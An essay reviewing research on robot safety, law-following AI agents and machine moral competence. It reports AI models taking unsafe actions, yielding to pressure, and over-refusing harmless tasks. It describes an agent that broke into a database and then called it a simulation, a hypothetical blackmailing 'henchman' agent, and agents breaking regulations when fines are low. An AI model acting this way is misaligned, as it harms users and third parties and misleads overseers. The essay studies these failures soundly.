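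In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14% of runs in chat to 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Claude Fable 5.2 and two GPT models showed no measurable increase. The GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, but Chang and colleagues recorded harm in 39% of runs with one of them, GPT-6 Astra. In Chang's scenes the image was often the model's only clue, while Alt's also used labels and laboratory records. The rate evidently depends a lot on the test, and we can't use either figure to predict what would happen in a real kitchen.

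Results on real hardware are similar. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, gave six models control of a pair of robot arms and ran 20 trials for each of four unsafe instructions. Four models refused in most trials when told to stab a baby doll. No model refused more than 5% of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water. The models seem to have learned to refuse violent-looking instructions more reliably than other dangerous ones.

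Since the chatbots of 2023, the main weakness has shifted from recognising household dangers to acting safely. Current models recognise most of these dangers when asked about them. The comparison is rough because the newer tests use different tasks. The newer tests also concentrate on injury and damage. None of them repeats the discrimination tests, and researchers test lawful conduct by AI agents separately, so a good score on these benchmarks is evidence about safety but not about legality or morality.

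### Whether one standard should come first

A robot that usually meets all three standards still needs a way to choose when they conflict. One proposal is to rank them in a fixed order, for example safety first, then law, then any other moral consideration. If the order is strict, the robot picks the safest option, considers the law only when options are equally safe, and turns to other moral considerations only when those options are also equally lawful.

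Azeem and colleagues come close to this view because they treat safety as a prerequisite. If any safety check fails, work on the robot stops until someone has found and fixed the cause, however useful the robot is. Knowing the order of the standards also lets users, inspectors and courts predict what a robot will do. Another reason to put the law above the robot's own moral judgement is that people disagree about morals, and legislation is how a democracy settles some of those disagreements. A manufacturer whose robots broke the law whenever its engineers thought it right would be imposing its engineers' morals on everyone else.

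A fixed order also makes a robot harder to talk out of a refusal. In Alt's tests, a simulated operator responded to refusals with reassurance, then authority, then insistence, and never addressed the hazard. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 such runs. Claude Fable 5.2 gave way in 54 of 220, although it almost never obeyed the original dangerous instruction when controlling the robot.

That firmness has drawbacks. When controlling the robot, the GPT models left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, though some of that was due to failed robot movements. When there was a safe way to do a hazardous task, they took it in only 16% of runs, compared with 53% for Claude Fable 5.2. Alt interprets this as a fixed priority on caution in certain kinds of scene, whereas the open-weight models prioritize obedience.

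A more basic problem with the strict order is that two options are almost never exactly equally safe, so the robot would hardly ever consider law or morality. A camera in the bathroom slightly lowers the risk of an undetected fall, and so does locking the front door to keep in a user who likes to walk alone. A strict safety-first rule would require both. The order also does not help when both sides of a conflict concern safety, as with the child's leg.

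Replacing "safest" with "safe enough" removes much of this difficulty. Every option below an agreed level of risk then counts as safe, and the choice among them can be made on legal and moral grounds. This is also closer to what engineers mean by safety. But someone has to set the level, and deciding how much risk an old woman may run for the sake of her privacy is a moral judgement. Applying the first standard in the order, safety, therefore requires moral judgement too.

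Whether an act is acceptable also depends on context. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot told to show someone a photograph and say that everything will be safe if they hand over $200. This sounds like blackmail in an office, but it may be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. No ranking helps until the robot has worked out which situation it is in, and written rules have the same problem when they conflict.

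A fixed order seems right for a short list of severe harms, especially while models still put medicine within a baby's reach. It is a poor way to make a care robot's everyday decisions. In cases between these, much depends on who may overrule the robot and how. Alt suggests that anyone overriding the robot should have to name the specific hazard, so "it's fine" would not be enough. The tests left out people who are entitled to accept a risk to themselves, such as the ALMI robot's user when she is lying on the floor and tells it not to call anyone.

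## What it means for a machine to obey the law

A law against theft applies to people, and to companies and governments only through the humans who act for them. An animal can carry off a purse without breaking any law, and the old practice of putting animals on trial now seems bizarre. A care robot that transfers its user's savings to a stranger is much like the animal. Unless some person meant it to happen, nobody has committed theft. A court may still make the owner or the manufacturer pay, but that does not establish what the law required of the robot.

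In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents and require people to design agents that fulfill those duties. Such an agent would refuse to break the law even if the person it works for ordered it to. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and court decisions as lawyers do, which language models have made plausible.

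### Duties without rights

The proposal treats an AI agent as a *legal actor*. The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, but would not have to make it a legal person, which also has rights. The law already separates rights from duties for newborn babies, who have rights but no duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that anything able to reason about the law and adjust its behaviour can have duties. We do not blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

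The clearest historical case of duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention for completeness and reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025) offers a milder comparison in *The Law-Following AI Framework* with Spain's entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. But the tax office can seize an estate's assets, whereas a robot owns nothing and has no reason to fear prison.

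In practice, the proposal therefore works through duties on people. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, or a government office might have to show that its agent does so before using it. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for placing duties on the machine as well, rather than only forbidding people to deploy machines that do what would be illegal for a human. First, an employer is automatically liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, so a court that wants to extend this rule to AI agents must be able to call the agent's act wrongful. Second, people could otherwise avoid legal duties by replacing a human assistant with software. These are good reasons to judge a machine's conduct in legal terms, but they don't show that the machine itself has duties to anyone.

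More than forty scholars discussed the idea at Cambridge in August 2025. Some worried that calling the agent a legal actor would draw attention away from its developers (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Others thought that nobody could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this second point, so "duties without rights" may have to include a few rights.

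The original proposal covers software that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. It leaves out robots because progress in robotics seemed slower, but the argument applies to them too.

### The henchman

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast their law-following agent with an *AI henchman*, which is loyal in everything to its principal, the person it acts for. A henchman obeys the law whenever getting caught would hurt its principal more than the offence would help, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Suppose a son asks the software that manages his mother's household to move her savings into his account. A henchman working for the son would estimate the chance that anyone will notice. A law-following agent would refuse, as a human bookkeeper should, because an agent's duty of obedience has never covered unlawful orders.

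An AI henchman could also be more useful to criminals than a human accomplice, because it would not betray them for a lighter sentence and they could erase its memory. In one of the scholars' hypothetical cases, an agent in a chat group notices that a 16-year-old has made $100,000 on a cryptocurrency. It fabricates pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to everyone he knows unless he hands over 90% of the money. Most people would be horrified to own such an agent, but many might not mind one that broke minor laws for them, so developers would have customers for that kind of agent.

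O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to built-in moral values that the user cannot override, because elected legislatures make law, people mostly agree on its sources, and courts can settle disputes about it. They do not claim that law is enough by itself or that agents should never reason morally. They are most confident about requiring law-following from agents that exercise government power, because officials' legal immunities make later lawsuits a weak deterrent. They are unsure how far to require it elsewhere, so a household robot is one of the less certain cases for their proposal.

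### Intent and reasonable care

Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, including the Pennsylvania offence of pretending to inform the police. Did Claude Haiku 4.5 know that it had no information when it sent its tip about the Philadelphia murder?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to answer such questions. A court could assume that the model knew any information it received. The page about the killing didn't describe a perpetrator, so under this approach the court would find that the model knew it had nothing to report. A court could also read the model's written reasoning or use research on its internal workings. Written reasoning is risky evidence, however. Claude Mythos 5 described its break-in to a security company's database as part of a simulation, and a court that accepted this description would excuse the break-in.

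The simplest option is to drop the mental element and define a parallel offence for machines. The scholars mark it with an asterisk, so that "deceptive business practice*" would mean making the false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. This works well as an instruction to designers, who want to prevent false statements whether or not anyone is to blame, but only if the definition keeps the clause about information. A rule against all false reports would also cover honest mistakes, such as reporting a new cleaner as a burglar, and would teach a robot never to call the police.

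Workshop participants split evenly on whether a human's mental state is a fact about inner experience or whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the behavioural view. That seems right for everyday legal purposes, since it lets a court say that an agent intended to defraud someone without first deciding whether the agent is conscious.

Reasonable care raises a different difficulty, because the standard is deliberately vague. No statute specifies how long a robot that has mopped the kitchen must warn people about the wet floor. Language models seem able to imitate how people judge such cases. A workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a study in which jurors judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and benefit, and language models did the same. But agreeing with jurors about a described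 case doesn't show that a model would take care in a real kitchen, since models that recognise household dangers still often fail to avoid them.

The human standard may also be too low for a machine that never gets tired. One proposal discussed at the workshop would call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. An inspector could apply this test to a fleet of 10,000 mopping robots, but it would be little use to someone who slipped on one floor, because a robot with an excellent record can still have been careless in that case.

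### Which law, and who interprets it

A robot that relays a phone call may connect two places with different laws. Some US states let one participant record a call, while others require everyone's consent. The robot can comply with both laws by following the stricter one. This approach doesn't work if one country's court orders a company to hand over recordings that another country's privacy law forbids it to release. No design can satisfy both, so the robot should stop and pass the decision to a person. The original proposal assumes for simplicity that everything happens in the United States, so it does little to resolve such conflicts.

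Unjust laws are a more serious problem. The argument from legitimacy depends on democratic law-making, so it gives an agent little reason to obey a dictator's decrees. Even democracies have passed cruel laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. But letting the robot decide which laws are unjust would again put its engineers' morals above the law. A partial answer is to let the agent openly refuse to help enforce a cruel law, but forbid it to resist by deception or force. If the refusal is mistaken, a human can still do the job. This does not help a user who needs the robot's help to do something harmless but illegal.

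Most people also break minor laws that nobody expects them to keep. If a robot accompanying its user to the shops refuses to cross an empty street against the light, it delays her for no good reason. O'Keefe and colleagues think it much more important that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and doubt that agents should never take an action they predict may be unlawful. The workshop report warns that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. But people tolerate small breaches on the assumption that they stay small, and an agent that ignores a parking rule on behalf of a million drivers has nearly the same effect as repealing it. How much lawbreaking to allow an agent may therefore depend on how many copies of it are in use, as well as on the law in question.

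An agent that relied on its own reading of the law in cases like these could reach strange conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges do when a question of state law is unsettled. The prediction must leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or hiding the evidence. This approach also doesn't work for questions that are unlikely ever to reach a court, probably including most legal questions that come up in a kitchen.

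Prediction also makes individual judges more powerful. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one eccentric judge could change their behaviour overnight. The scholars suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Until something like this exists, the developer decides, through training and instructions, whether an agent follows a law's wording or its purpose.

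### What agents do when the law gets in the way

Three recent studies tested whether AI agents obey the law while doing ordinary office work. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models harmless requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. They wrote 60 requests and generated variations to make 600, covering data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. In one, an agent at a car insurer has to summarise a dashcam video, including the relevant sounds. It can search the audio for horns and collisions, but if it also switches on voice detection, the test counts this as a breach of EU data protection law.

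The models acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of the trials that counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best and Qwen3 14B worst, though the margins of error are about nine points either way. Among the three Qwen models, the smallest did best. Adding the relevant legislation to the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way, and telling it to comply made a negligible difference.

These figures probably overstate how often the models broke the law. The scoring ignored some justifications that EU law allows, such as a company's legitimate interest in processing the data. In the insurance scenario, the agent also had instructions to be as comprehensive as it could and not to ask for permission, which encouraged it to collect too much. The researchers discarded trials in which the model never used the required tool, leaving only about 30% of trials in the worst-affected category. The study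 is better evidence that mid-2025 models told to be thorough don't hold back for legal reasons than of how often they break the law.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on a simpler legal question. Eleven models had to choose a picture for a website, a T-shirt or cap, or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and the other half were copyrighted stock photographs that looked equally good. The agents could tell them apart by opening a file with a copyright notice, and a lawful picture always suited the task. Each configuration ran 240 times, and 176 people did equivalent tasks. The table shows how often each group chose a copyrighted picture, as a range across models and tasks.

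| Instruction | Closed models | Open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
| Respect copyright | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent that chose at random would break the rule about half the time. Without a reminder, the open-weight models did hardly better. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations. In about 45, the agent had never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it had read the notice but lost track of it, or assumed that the user had already cleared any picture in the project folder. Only about ten involved an agent that put the user's wishes above the law.

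Closed models broke the rule less often when the user told them not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned copyright. The researchers suggest that mentioning licences may have prompted the models to think about them. People did the opposite, breaking the rule more often when told not to worry. A reminder to respect copyright nearly eliminated violations among people, but the best models still broke the rule about 10% of the time. These models are now at least a year old, but the human comparison makes this the most informative of the three studies.

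Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models, ten of them open-weight, play a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat. The models' instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. In its strictest wording, the regulation required a supplier with an environmental management certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

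When the rule was a plain command with no penalty attached, ten of the twelve models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the amount saved by breaking the rule. Compliance fell in seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, where it dropped from 100% to 34%. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance. Economists found a similar effect at day-care centres, where parents came late more often after a fine was introduced because they treated it as a price. An agent that compares the fine with the saving is reasoning like the henchman described by O'Keefe and colleagues, even though nobody told it to break the law.

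Across all the wordings and penalties, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Time pressure reduced it the most. Every model complied 9% of the time or less when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, the fine was small, and the instructions contained no general order to obey the law. Adding an order to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. In these runs, though, the instructions stated only that a regulation covered such purchases, without commanding anything, so some of the failures may reflect doubt about what the rule required.

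Ignorance of the rule cannot explain most of the violations, because in 96% of 6,743 cases the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it then broke. This helps anyone who reviews the agent's work. Okamoto and colleagues also found that asking a model to double-check its choice often led it to correct itself. The twelve models are mostly cheaper ones that companies can run themselves, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

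The studies suggest that knowing the law is no longer the main obstacle. An agent also has to notice that a legal question has come up, look for the relevant facts, and treat the answer as binding even when the user is in a hurry. A short reminder helped a great deal with copyright, where a single notice settled the matter, but pages of legislation did not help in the European test, where the model had to work out which setting on which tool was unlawful.

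### Legality as a floor

If legality is the minimum standard for moral conduct, a machine that breaks the law always acts unacceptably, and obeying the law may not be enough. The visitor who needs someone else's inhaler is a counterexample to the claim that breaking the law is always unacceptable, though a robot that understood the whole law, including the defence of necessity, would have less trouble with his case. Cruel laws have no such built-in remedy. The standard therefore holds for serious offences such as theft, assault and fraud, but lesser rules are better treated as strong reasons that an emergency can outweigh.

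Even this minimum would protect people in care a good deal, often from those closest to them. The robot's principal may be the son who pays for it, while his mother has to live with it. A law-following robot would not help him forge her signature, take her savings or secretly record her visitors. It also would not lock the front door to keep her safe, since in most countries it is illegal to lock in an adult who can decide for herself.

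Privacy would probably be harder to secure. Suppose a care home asks its robot for a full summary of a resident's day. The robot faces much the same choice as the insurance agent with the dashcam video. A model that switches everything on when asked to be thorough would also record the neighbour who dropped by. The same recording might be lawful in a private home, since EU data protection law exempts purely household activities, but the neighbour might mind just as much.

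The law leaves open much of what makes a robot bearable to live with, including whether it should lie about an old friend and how many lunchtime reminders it should give. Sometimes the law determines only who gets to decide. For example, the ALMI robot's user is usually entitled to refuse help after a fall if she is capable of making that decision. The robot still has to judge, a minute after the fall, whether she is capable and how to ask her again.

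## What moral competence consists of

It takes several abilities to judge whether a woman on the floor is capable of refusing help and to ask her again in a way she will accept. Malle and Scheutz set out to list these abilities by asking which capacities ordinary people expect of one another, without trying to settle what true morality is. They assumed that people will expect at least some of the same capacities from a robot they live with.

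Their 2014 list had four components: a system of norms with the language for discussing it, moral cognition and affect (feelings and emotions), moral decision making and action, and moral communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015) lists five, with norms and moral vocabulary separated. The split is useful because either can be present without much of the other. A toddler may stop hitting before she can say that hitting is wrong, and a machine can use the word "wrong" fluently without any norm affecting what it does. *Learning How to Behave* (2019) calls norms and vocabulary the constituents of moral competence, and judgement, action and communication its activities.

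### Norms and the words for them

People hold an enormous number of norms, but only a few are active at once. Malle and Scheutz explain that the place, the time of day, and people's roles and relationships each activate a set of norms, so we behave differently in an office and a bathroom without having to think about it. Which norm matters most depends on the situation. We keep adjusting our norms as we see what others expect and punish. Norms also come in levels, so a concrete rule, such as not eating with one's fingers, can serve a broader principle of politeness, which in turn serves a value such as respect.

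Engineers already know how to give robots goals, but Malle (2016), in *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality*, thinks a norm is more than a kind of goal, because it involves what other people do and expect and often requires something the agent would rather not do. The best evidence that a child has grasped a norm comes from situations in which the child would prefer to break it. For the ALMI robot, getting the user to eat lunch is a goal, and not talking over her phone call is a norm that limits how the robot may pursue that goal.

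A machine therefore needs to identify a manageable set of relevant norms from what it perceives, and to reorder them when they conflict. Malle considers it pointless to program the whole network of norms in advance, so the machine also has to learn. In 2015, he and Scheutz thought all this was achievable with the AI of the time, at least in a restricted setting such as caring for older people at home.

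A care robot without norms would carry out a task such as serving lunch in whatever way worked, even if that meant calling through the bathroom door or naming the user's pills in front of a neighbour. But a robot could not really lack only norms, because the other elements of moral competence depend on them. Without norms, it might know the word "rude" but could not tell what was rude in the user's home.

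Moral vocabulary covers norms ("fair", "ought to"), violations ("reckless", "thief", "knowingly") and responses to violations ("reprimand", "excuse", "forgiveness"). People make fine distinctions between these words. In an experiment that Malle describes, 300 people rated 28 verbs of moral criticism on properties such as how strongly the critic felt and how bad the offence was. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the verbs: how intense the criticism is, and whether the critic directs it at the offender, as in scolding a carer, or expresses it to someone else, as in complaining about her to a friend. Malle suggested that engineers start a robot off with a few typical verbs of each kind. This advice is now largely obsolete because language models learn the whole vocabulary from text.

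Without moral vocabulary, the ALMI robot might still wait for the phone call to end. But if its user said "promise you won't tell my daughter", it would not recognize that she was asking for a commitment. It would also have to learn every norm by trial and correction, because nobody could explain one to it.

### Judging, acting and explaining

Moral judgement happens at two levels. People see very quickly that something bad has happened, for instance that someone has hit a child. Blame takes longer, because it depends on who caused the event and whether they did so intentionally. People look for the reason if the act was intentional, and otherwise ask whether the person could and should have prevented the event.

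Malle and Scheutz illustrate moral judgement with a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people assume that she did it intentionally. If they then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the theft has an understandable motive. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, it was an accident. To make such judgements, a machine has to divide what it sees and hears into events, compare them with the relevant norms, and then reason about causes, intentions and what could have gone differently.

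A care robot that lacked only judgement could follow its own rules perfectly and still treat everything other people did as equally acceptable. If it saw a visitor steal the user's bank card, it would go on helping him as usual. It would treat a carer who forgot to refill the pill box the same as one who was selling the pills.

The fourth element, moral decision and action, is separate because people who can spot a violation do not always avoid committing one. Young children notice many violations but often have trouble building norms into their own plans, and many of the models Chang and colleagues tested had similar trouble with household dangers. To act well, a machine has to work out its options, look for missing information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose an action it can still revise. Malle and Scheutz regard this as ordinary decision making constrained by norms.

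Malle gives a harder case, in which a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine and the doctor who must approve it cannot be reached. A robot with norms and judgement could describe the conflict well, but it would still have to act, even if only by refusing, staying with the patient and continuing to look for another doctor.

Moral communication matters because, according to Malle and Scheutz, morality's most important social function is to let people regulate each other's behaviour. A morally competent robot would be able to criticise others and explain its own behaviour. If it broke a norm on purpose, people would expect a reason that justifies the act, such as that it interrupted a phone call because a pan was on fire. If it broke one by accident, they would expect a cause that excuses it, and perhaps an account of what it should have done instead. The robot therefore has to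 distinguish the movements it planned from those it didn't.

A morally competent robot also has to know when not to criticize people. Malle and Scheutz expect people to regard robots as low in status, and a low-status member of a household is not always free to criticize the others. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to criticism from a robot.

If the robot lacked only communication, it could have good reasons for postponing a reminder or calling for help, but the user would never learn them. It would sweep up her broken vase without saying anything. If her son told it to lie about her friend's call, it could decline to lie, but it couldn't tell him why it was wrong to ask.

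### Whether the robot has to feel anything

Noticing a violation often makes people feel bad, but psychologists disagree about what the feeling does. It may mark the event as important, motivate a search for the cause, or bias that search towards finding someone to blame. Malle and Scheutz found no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires feeling, and noted that some people judge with very little of it. They cite a study of criminal psychopaths, which is an awkward example because it suggests that a person can judge normally without feeling and still behave terribly. The study therefore supports leaving affect out of judgement better than it supports leaving affect out of action. The 2019 version of the list calls the element simply "moral judgment".

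On action, M. R. LaChat argued that a moral robot must have empathy, the ability to feel others' pain. Malle and Scheutz reply that feeling someone's pain does not make an act good, since a person can feel it and still be cruel. They argue that empathy is valuable because it usually leads people to reduce pain, and that a robot that reduced pain by paying close attention to people's states would do just as well. They would look for caring in the robot's behaviour, such as how readily it attends to someone, helps them and gives them priority.

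Guilt is a useful test of this view because it has a fairly clear function, which is to make people more careful after they have done harm. Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making Moral Machines*, cite work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed a module that tightens a military robot's constraints in response to the results of its actions. They argue that a machine can get the benefits of guilt this way without feeling anything. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, find it hard to see how guilt could help an agent that does not experience it. This seems too strong as a claim about behaviour, because one can check whether the robot becomes more careful. But someone the robot has hurt may also want it to feel sorry, which tightening its constraints does not achieve.

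Function alone is also not enough when a robot talks to people. Malle and Scheutz admit that a robot could upset a listener by coldly assigning "a significant amount of blame" to a man who had hit a child, so they think robots may need to express criticism with fitting intensity. A robot without feelings would then be pretending to be outraged. Formosa and Ryan compare this to acting on stage, which deceives nobody who knows it is a pretence. They make an exception for young children, who may not know, and the same exception should presumably cover some people with dementia, who are among the most likely users of a care robot.

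Affect therefore seems unnecessary for judgement and probably for action, as long as something else serves the same function, but it is harder to replace in an apology.

### Degrees, free will and the self

Earlier writers mostly asked whether a robot could be a moral agent, and proposed tests such as consciousness, free will or a soul. Malle and Scheutz thought these tests raised more questions than they answered. Treating moral competence as a list of capacities avoids those questions, because a machine can have some capacities without others, and can have each to some degree. We already think this way about children, and about patients whose illness has damaged one moral ability but not others. The standard can also vary with the job, since a rescue robot and a kitchen robot need different capacities. In 2019 Malle and Scheutz judged that robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence",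 which treats competence as a matter of degree.

Moral competence requires choice. Malle and Scheutz cite research finding that ordinary people take free will to mean little more than being able to choose and to carry out one's intentions without much obstruction. A robot that uses what it knows to pursue its goals can do this. Malle and Scheutz use this research to answer sceptics who infer that choice requires a will that prior causes do not determine, which a computer presumably lacks. They add a more demanding condition, that the robot must be able to take blame into account the next time it chooses, so a robot that forgot every correction would fail however clever its choices were.

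Nothing on the list requires a reflective self either, meaning an agent that thinks about who it is and who it wants to become. The robot has to monitor itself well enough to tell a planned movement from a slip, but it could do much of that with a good log of its plans and actions. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, and blame it, once it appears to have norms and at least one other element on the list, but this prediction doesn't settle whether people would be right to hold it responsible.

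### Other definitions

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". This definition puts conduct first, but taken literally it is too broad. It would count Moor's cash machine as morally competent, because the machine acts in accordance with honesty every time it pays out the right amount.

In practice, Kilov and colleagues ask for much more. They test whether a language model can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, say why they matter, reach an overall judgement, and notice what else it would need to know. All five abilities concern judgement rather than action, so the tests cover only part of the definition. They do show that a model can be good at one part of judgement and bad at another. When the researchers hid the relevant facts of 12 new stories among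 irrelevant ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than members of the public at finding them, but better at noticing what information was missing. The comparison put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had selected the best of several human answers to each story.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a much stricter definition, which limits moral competence to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models probably don't meet it. But this definition builds in moral agency and so rules out every robot on the market, which makes it no help to an engineer who wants to know whether a particular robot can be trusted with the pill box. It is more useful as a warning to buyers, who may hear "morally competent" and assume that the robot cares about them.

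A different objection is that a list of elements, however complete, is not yet a competence. Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, takes this objection from the psychologist Georg Lind, who criticized theories that treat the parts of moral behaviour as "separable objects". Lind defines moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion instead of violence, deceit and force. He distinguishes it from moral orientation, the principles a person prefers. Competence is the ability to apply those principles consistently, and with the right distinctions, as situations change. Lind sees the two as aspects of the same behaviour, not parts that someone could install or leave out. Schmiljun objects to Malle's suggestion that designers might give a robot some competences and not others.

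The complaint is partly unfair, since Malle and Scheutz say that the other elements depend on norms, and studies of children and patients show that a person can have some moral abilities without others. But it does identify a weakness in testing each element separately, because a robot could pass all five tests while judging other people by one set of norms and acting on another. To rule this out, an examiner would have to test the same norm across all the elements, for example by checking that a robot which calls lying wrong also notices a carer's lie, refuses to lie for the son, and can explain why.

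Lind's definition fits the case of the patient who begs for morphine better than the case of the lunchtime reminder. No universal principle determines how often a robot may interrupt a phone call, and much of what a care robot has to get right is similar. Schmiljun thinks the two accounts could be merged, with Malle's system of norms supplying the orientation. He also doubts that a robot vacuum cleaner needs moral competence.

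### The claim that social robots must be morally competent

Put together from Malle and Scheutz's various papers, the argument that every social robot must have moral competence runs roughly as follows:

1. A social robot works among people, where an ordinary situation can at any moment turn into one in which the robot harms or wrongs someone by what it does or fails to do.
2. Its designers cannot foresee all these situations, and there is often no time to ask a human.
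3. The robot can reliably avoid the harm only if it can recognise such situations and resolve them roughly as a competent person would.
4. It is wrong to place a robot among people if it will harm or wrong them in ways its makers could have avoided.

A social robot must therefore be morally competent or not be deployed at all. Scheutz puts the claim about reliability very strongly, calling the building of morally competent robots "the only way to minimize human harm" (quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*). Malle states the moral premise more cautiously, saying that it may be unethical to deploy a care robot with no knowledge of basic social norms.

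### Safe machines instead of moral ones

The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject the argument that robots need moral reasoning because they could do harm. They criticize the idea of artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety and security without a human's input at the time. They argue that almost anything can do harm in the wrong situation. If potential harm were enough to call for moral reasoning, kettles and televisions would need it too, especially once they are online and can leak their owners' data.

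Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is in such situations all day, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that monitors emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but it only informs the operator, who decides what to do. Designers can prevent most harm in familiar ways, such as putting a guard on a lawnmower or a sensor in a lift door, or keeping a machine out of places where it is dangerous.

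They also doubt that we know what we would be asking the robot to do. For example, if an elderly person tells a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether a good robot would bring it. Calling such a machine "moral" also encourages its user to think that it cares about her. They conclude by asking for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough for a robot in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing allows harm, as when someone falls into a river; when the robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot nurse would with scarce medicine; and when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her pills. Even then, they would only build a robot that reasons morally if handing the decision to a human is impossible,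 too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A relative would usually pour the wine, out of respect for an adult's choice. A robot that can weigh that choice against the adult's health seems better than one with a fixed limit of three glasses.

They also point out that keeping machines in restricted spaces has a drawback. Robbins has proposed enclosing the tasks of other AI systems so that nothing unexpected can get in, as a dishwasher does with washing up. For self-driving cars, the enclosure would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still be exposed to human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than self-driving cars.

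The ALMI robot example supports Formosa and Ryan on a point that neither side emphasizes, which is that handing a decision to a human is not always neutral. If the user has fallen and tells the robot not to call anyone, calling an operator to ask what to do goes against her refusal. And for a human to decide when to interrupt her phone calls, someone would have to watch her kitchen all day. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the user and the designers should settle these questions in advance, for instance by agreeing that the robot will always call after a fall. That would work well, but only for situations that someone anticipates, such as falls.

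### An Aristotelian criticism

Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but for what they consider deeper reasons. Against Formosa and Ryan, they argue that moral machines are not inevitable. Robots will have to weigh one patient against another only if people put them in that position, and a law could forbid it or require a human to decide. The existence of landmines does not oblige anyone to use them. This is a good answer to the argument that moral machines are coming anyway, but it does not show that keeping them out is better, because a person who falls at home with no robot and no carer has no help getting up.

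Sison and Redín's main objection concerns what a moral agent is. They argue that a machine can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which comes from the people who designed it. Even if its algorithm contains ethical rules, it is still just following an algorithm. They also use Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or making, and *praxis*, or acting. They class what machines do as making, whose goal is a product or result outside the maker. In moral action, the good is inseparable from the person who acts and from the rest of that person's life. On this view, nobody can be morally good in only one part of life, the way someone can be good only at chess.

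If this is right, no present machine is a moral agent, and perhaps none ever will be. Malle and Scheutz can accept that because they separate competence from agency. A robot that cannot choose its own ends may still notice that its user is refusing help, and respond more or less well. They disagree with Sison and Redín about whether moral competence comes in degrees. For Malle and Scheutz, a robot that handles meals and reminders properly has part of moral competence, while for Sison and Redín it has none of what makes conduct moral and is better called "reliable". Their positions are closer in practice, since Sison and Redín welcome Formosa and Ryan's advice to judge case by case, which they liken to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

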